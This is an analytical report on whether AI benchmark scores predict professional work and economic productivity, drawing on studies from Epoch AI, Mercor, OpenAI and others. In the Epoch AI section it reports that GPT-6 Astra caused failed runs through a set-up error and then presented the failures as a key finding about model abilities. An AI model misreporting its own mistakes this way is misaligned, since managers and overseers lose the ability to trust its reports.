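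For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors again differed by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism, so a good fit doesn't show that the same number would predict professional work.

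Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who uses an academic test as a substitute for a professional one. If the abilities are separate, a GPQA score predicts the quality of a tax return only as long as the developer also trains its models on tax work. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for separate abilities.

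### Adding professional benchmarks to the analysis

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested whether professional benchmarks form a separate group. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on July 6, 2026, for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. Zhu classed four of the 12 as economic: a set of banking workflows, two tests of agents that use tools or a command line, and GDPval-AA.

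The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. The whole set had only one factor by a standard statistical rule, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu fitted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share.

In that exploratory version, GDPval-AA was closely linked to one factor (0.84, where 0 means no link) and GPQA Diamond to another (0.95). But a test of broad knowledge was also linked to the GDPval-AA factor, at 0.69, so calling that factor "professional work" would be wrong.

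Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was too consistent to be chance with the best-fitting methods, but with methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average. Three of the 11 predictors were also economic benchmarks, so academic tests alone might predict less well.

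### Why high correlations don't help with the top models

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark whose scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank correctly.

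A buyer usually compares models of similar age and strength. The correlation in such a group is lower, and a standard formula gives a rough estimate:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of academic scores among the models being compared, divided by the spread across all models. The formula assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter around the line throughout.

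| Spread of academic scores | If the full correlation is 0.79 | If the full correlation is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Half as wide | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| A tenth as wide | 0.13 | 0.20 |

For the five models in the GDPval and APEX comparison, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4. This apparent agreement is entirely due to GPT-4o, which is far behind the others on both benchmarks. Without it, the correlation falls to −0.2.

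In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so this gap amounts to roughly four months of progress. When models are this close, a developer's particular strengths can easily outweigh the difference in general capability.

### ORQA: exam questions about real occupations

GDPval differs from GPQA in both subject matter and format, so comparing them can't show which difference changes the ranking of models. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) keeps the exam format but takes its subject matter from occupations. Its 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 occupations, including manual ones that GDPval leaves out, such as sheet metal work.

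For each occupation, the team listed trusted publishers, such as regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. A program found documents on those publishers' websites, and GPT-4o extracted short passages and turned them into questions with six options. The passage had to support the correct answer. One question is about the limit a federal guideline sets on a vet's exposure to anaesthetic gas during surgery on a large animal, which is two parts per million over one hour.

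Automated checks then removed faulty questions and any that three smaller models all answered correctly. Those three are also among the 15 models tested, which puts them at a disadvantage in the ranking. The team had adjusted the checks to match the judgments of two human annotators, but the checks agreed with the annotators only about 67% of the time.

The models first answered without web access, and random guessing would score 16.7%. In another version they saw no options and wrote a short reply, which three automated graders marked:

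| Model | Multiple choice | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 50.6% |

Removing the answer options lowered these models' scores by six to nine points and swapped the top two, which scored close together in both versions. Web search made a larger difference, raising the leading models to 78–80% on multiple choice. Many of the failures therefore came from not knowing a rule that a worker would look up. One question for flight attendants depends on the boarding pay in a single airline's union contract, which few flight attendants at other airlines would know.

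ORQA's ranking agrees closely with those of the professional benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for GDPval and 0.92 for GDPval-AA. But the GDPval correlation is based on only five models, and the GDPval-AA correlation on 11, including some much weaker models. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent models swapped places, and a random order would agree at least that closely about 4% of the time. Academic tests with no occupational content also correlate strongly with professional ones, so the agreement can't be attributed to ORQA's subject matter.

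The results by occupation are more revealing. Krishnan and colleagues sorted nine occupations by how well models do on GDPval, and the average ORQA scores for the three groups follow from their figures:

| Win rate on GDPval | Occupations | Average ORQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Lawyers, personal financial advisors, real estate sales agents | 46% |
| 25% to 49% | Industrial and mechanical engineers, software developers, financial managers, real estate brokers | 63% |
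| Below 25% | Nurse practitioners | 83% |

Krishnan and colleagues see "directional agreement" between the two tests, but these averages show the opposite. Models score lowest on ORQA in the occupations where they score highest on GDPval. For lawyers, the paper attributes this to the difference in output, since ORQA requires one exact provision and GDPval requires a long document. That would make format more important than subject matter, but each occupation has only three to nine ORQA questions, so the reversal could be due to chance. The table also compares how hard the occupations are, and a test could put the occupations in the wrong order of difficulty and still rank the models correctly.

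Some evidence suggests that subject matter helps too. For *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations, then used an automated grader to compare ten models' replies with o3-mini's. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, they predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did. Wan and colleagues estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's tasks more than $500,000, but they acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to real deliverables.

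### When an academic test is enough

An academic test is usually enough to discard weak models or to follow progress over several years. Zhu's results give a rough idea of how large a gap it takes. When the average of the other benchmarks predicts an economic score, it typically misses by 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread among the 96 configurations. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of predicting their order correctly is:

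| Predicted gap between two models | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 93% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 65% |

At the smallest of these gaps, the prediction would rank the worse model first about one time in three. A single academic test would probably predict less accurately than an average of 11 benchmarks, and a saturated test such as GPQA Diamond no longer shows a meaningful gap between the leading models. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, so that the ranking doesn't mainly reflect general progress.

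Exam-style questions can also be a good substitute when the job consists of answering closed questions. A safety office that wants a model to look up exposure limits could learn a lot by testing it on ORQA's questions with web search switched on. But Krishnan and colleagues caution that a correct answer shows that the model agrees with an official source, not that it would make the right decision at work.

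An academic score is a poor guide for choosing between leading models when the work will be delivered as files. It also can't show that a model matches professionals at their work, because academic tests don't compare the model's deliverables with theirs. The professional benchmark has to fit the job too. In 2025, a firm that wanted client presentations had reason to try Claude Opus 4.1 first, while one that wanted written answers from documents it had already gathered had better reason to start with GPT-5.

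## What a score says about real work

A benchmark score translates into economic gains only if the model can do the tasks at least as well as the people now paid to do them and can handle the rest of the job. People must then use the model and produce more as a result. The best models already beat people on some professional tasks, but there is much less evidence that they can do whole jobs, and little sign yet that they have made national economies more productive.

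### Accountants and Claude on the same tasks

Many human baselines make poor comparisons. HealthBench's physicians wrote replies in a format they don't normally use, and GDPval's professionals wrote the requests that they then answered. A better method is to give people tasks they have never seen and grade their work with the rubric used for the models. Mercor did this in 2026 with tasks from its accounting benchmark, APEX-Accounting.

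*The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Mercor, 2026) covers the month-end close, in which accountants check a company's records and finalise its books for the month. More than 40 accounting professionals with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks. The tasks are set at fictional companies, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and accounting software. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 1,475 criteria, and the highest reported score is 71.5%.

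Most of the models' failures come from reasoning rather than searching. Mercor attributed 19 of the 24 failures it classified for Claude Fable 5 to reasoning, and 21 of 28 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a model might spot a discrepancy early and then contradict that finding in the final journal entry.

For the human comparison, Mercor simplified some of the tasks into four month-end scenarios. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports how 12 licensed accountants and Claude Opus 5 did on them. Each scenario required them to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

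| | 12 accountants, without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor based the accountants' cost on the median US wage for the job. The cost is per criterion met, so the accountants' mistakes raise it. If they had met every criterion in the same time, it would have been about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times Claude's cost. Neither the accountants' cost nor Claude's appears to include a senior colleague's time checking the table.

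Twelve accountants are enough to establish a gap this large. If their average scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the 37% would be about 16 points, and even the best accountant did worse than Claude. Four tasks are a weaker basis for a general claim, because Claude's 20 attempts were repeated runs of the same four scenarios, and the Wilson interval for four successes out of four starts at 51%. The simplification also matters, since no model scores above 71.5% on the full benchmark. Models also do far worse on Surge AI's whole tax assignments, though the grading there is stricter.

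Mercor calls the participants junior, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience and many firms would give them a higher title. The experts who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants' average falls between the two, so there is no reason to think they made an unusually poor effort.

Companies close their books every month with accountants like these, so the 37% doesn't mean that accountants get most of their work wrong. The tasks came from a benchmark that Mercor had built to make models fail, so they contained requirements that were hard to spot and depended on one another. One overlooked number could ruin a score. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and hadn't worked with the company in earlier months.

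This problem will probably grow. Barton writes that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. A low human score on a task like that shows little about how well people do their jobs.

Mercor also has a financial interest in the result, because a study showing that models have mastered the old tasks helps it sell harder ones. But Barton writes that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable, and that Mercor considered not publishing them because people might misread them.

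The study doesn't measure how much AI helps accountants, which would be the most useful comparison for an accounting firm. Mercor had planned to measure this but dropped it because the models alone scored 100%, which left no room for improvement. A firm would still want to know whether an accountant who uses Claude finishes sooner and catches more errors, or trusts a wrong table because it looks complete.

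The comparison does show roughly how fast models improved on this kind of work. GPT-4o scored close to zero on the four scenarios, o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI got closer to testing a whole job by giving models the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

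In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. If an employee had submitted work at that level, a manager would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

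The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and less well on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

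In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with too much information. A staff designer made a simple, clean one from the same request. The models could also suggest promising research directions, but they had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that meeting 65% of the rubric may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met mostly the easier items.

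Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and the 100% standard is hard to interpret. Epoch AI expects finished work to score 100%, while the models were scored on a single unaided attempt. A new employee's first draft might also fall short, but the employee could ask what was wrong and fix it. Scoring staff under the same conditions would show how much of the 35% shortfall is specific to AI.

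The choice of tasks also lowers the score. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. If the model had scored 100% on it and all tasks counted equally, the average would be about 68% instead of 65%. The effect is small so far, but if Epoch AI kept removing tasks that models had mastered, the average could stay near 65% while AI took over more of the work.

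Stronger models haven't yet met the employee standard either. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met it, although the two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Four other models also fell short.

In another Epoch AI test, models had to carry out a complete research project. The goal was to find a new training method that would match one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Matching a published advance is a much higher standard than doing a researcher's ordinary work, so this result is less relevant to most jobs.

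### Do better scores lead to more use?

A study of ChatGPT's business customers found that weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April 20 and November 22, 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The study is reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

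OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also compares this growth with gains on GDPval. The share of requests that went to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Here it is 0.34², or about 12%, which leaves 88% to other causes and to chance. With only 19 departments, the correlation itself is also very uncertain. A standard method for its 95% interval first converts the correlation r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

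z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.34 and n = 19, z is 0.354 and the margin is 0.49, so the interval for z runs from −0.136 to 0.844. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. OpenAI would have needed about 34 departments to rule out zero with the same correlation.

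The true correlation may well be stronger than 0.34. GDPval has few tasks per occupation, so the measured gains contain a lot of noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in the measured gains were noise, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.34. On the other hand, staff in some departments may be quicker to try a new model, regardless of what it can do. OpenAI's researchers conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast use but "do not fully account for all of the factors".

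The comparison between departments also can't explain the overall growth. Lower prices, new features or habit could have raised frontier use in every department without changing the correlation.

Another estimate suggests that capability now matters less for demand than it did. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point increase in a model's measured intelligence was associated with nearly 69% more traffic from developers in late 2025, but only 20% more by October 2026. Perhaps more models can now do most of what developers want, so developers choose among them by price or speed.

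Counts of requests can also exaggerate how much useful work people get from a model. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That does not mean the legal department did 13 times as much legal work, because an agent produces a lot of text while it searches files and corrects itself, and some of its output goes unused.

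### Revenue and productivity

In August 2026, OpenAI published a study of its business customers that included their revenue. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, pointed out a small table in the study. After the researchers controlled for other differences between companies, revenue per employee had no significant association with how many messages staff sent or how much output they generated.

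The table shows that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use AI more intensively than similar companies. It can't be evidence that AI doesn't raise revenue, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. Fortune updated its newsletter to make this clear. Forlini also points out that OpenAI employs three of the study's five authors and paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

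Evidence on the whole economy is just as limited. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Those gains come from spending on AI and would exist even if nobody had used a model for anything useful. Furman calls the signs that AI has made work more productive "debatable and not large".

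Official statistics may be missing part of the effect. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that AI prices fell by about 52% a year after adjusting for the improving quality of the models on sale. The usual method, which follows the price of the same model over time, shows a fall of about 10% a year. Statisticians who use the usual method will understate how much the output of AI companies has grown.

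That would hide less of the national gain than it seems to. Businesses buy much of this AI as an input, and GDP counts only final products. If statisticians get the price of an input wrong, they credit the gain to the wrong companies, but the total hardly changes.

Zhu's price index uses benchmarks to adjust for quality. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an estimate of 0.73. Scores can therefore be good enough to choose between two models and still be far too unreliable to measure how much AI has improved.

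### Why scores can rise without much effect on output

Large gains on benchmarks and small gains in output are easier to reconcile with a rough calculation. The working time that AI saves across an economy is

share of working hours that suitable tasks make up × share of those hours in which people use AI × share of the time that AI saves

Suppose that tasks like those in benchmarks make up 20% of working hours and that people use AI for half of them. For a model that succeeds 85% of the time, GDPval's formula implies a time saving of 57%. Across the economy, that comes to 5.7% of all working hours, which would be hard to miss. The 20% and the half are invented, however, and each of the following changes would cut the saving to about a fifth:

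| Situation | Suitable tasks | AI used | Time saved | Working hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting assumptions | 20% | 50% | 57% | 5.7% |
| Few people use AI | 20% | 10% | 57% | 1.1% |
| Tests resemble only a small part of jobs | 4% | 50% | 57% | 1.1% |
| Review takes nearly 5 hours per task, not 2 | 20% | 50% | 11% | 1.1% |
| The model succeeds 39% of the time on real work | 20% | 50% | 11% | 1.1% |

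A saving of 1.1%, spread over several years, is hard to tell apart from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. National figures also can't show which of the four problems is responsible, so the argument has to rely on other evidence.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on the slow process of people and institutions adapting than on those improvements. A bank that gets a better model still has to decide who may use it, which records it may open and who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

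Usage data support them. Johnston and colleagues report that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agent Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven, despite growing more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI sells its customers similar models, so most of the difference must come from the organisations and the kind of work they do. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also reports a widening gap between the companies that use AI most and the rest.

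Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, know the latest models well and have tried to hand over their own tasks. They still do most of the work themselves because the models' output isn't good enough.

The untested parts of jobs probably account for much of the problem. In one GDPval task, the model plays a service representative at a government agency and only has to write an email about a retirement savings plan. A real representative may also have to deal with a confused reply. Brand and Burnham conclude that progress on such benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

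Mollick (2026) makes a similar point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He considers one of the strongest models close to the level of most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Barton says his accounting tasks didn't measure skills such as client communication and asking the right questions. If AI takes over the structured work, those skills will fill more of an accountant's day, and a benchmark of structured work will cover less of the job.

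Having to review a model's work reduces the gain even on tasks that models do fairly well, as the GDPval calculation by Patwardhan and colleagues showed. Review can be slow. In Epoch AI's token-budget case, the mistake was in the set-up of the experiment, so a reviewer would have had to check the individual runs as well as the report. Computing adds to the cost. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

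Scores may also overstate what models can do on unfamiliar work. Hong and colleagues compare some training to coaching a pupil for a school exam. The lower scores on Mercor's extended version of GDPval are consistent with this, though the new tasks may simply be harder. A model that has practised thousands of month-end closes has still learned something about accounting, but it is unclear how much of that carries over to a company with untidy books and its own procedures.

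### How soon the gains might show

AI companies have expected an effect for some time. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) compared AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which produced most of their value after firms found ways to use them on a large scale. It concluded that AI in business appeared to be entering that phase. Furman's assessment eleven months later suggests that the effect had not yet appeared in the national figures, though a year is a short test, since steam took decades.

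Hong and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect faster change. When a model meets only 65% of a task's requirements, someone has to find and fix every mistake, and much of the saving is lost. Once it reliably meets all of them, people can hand the task over. Output could therefore grow slowly for a long time while scores rise, then faster as models reach that point on one task after another. Epoch AI's charting task is an early example, and Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact as other tasks follow.

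Barton expects productivity gains in accounting in the coming years even if models stopped improving today. This is plausible for structured work like the four scenarios, where Claude took minutes and made no mistakes. But the gains depend on firms being willing to rely on the results, and so on the organisational changes that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise. Epoch AI, for example, has only partly automated its charts, even though the model usually gets them right.

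Data on individual companies could help settle the disagreement. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, output per worker should already be growing faster at companies that use AI heavily than at similar companies. If the models' weaknesses on whole jobs matter more, heavy users should gain little until the models improve. OpenAI has usage records for its business customers and matched them with earlier revenue for its August study. Adding those customers' revenue after they adopted ChatGPT would allow a first comparison, although companies that adopted early may have been growing faster anyway.
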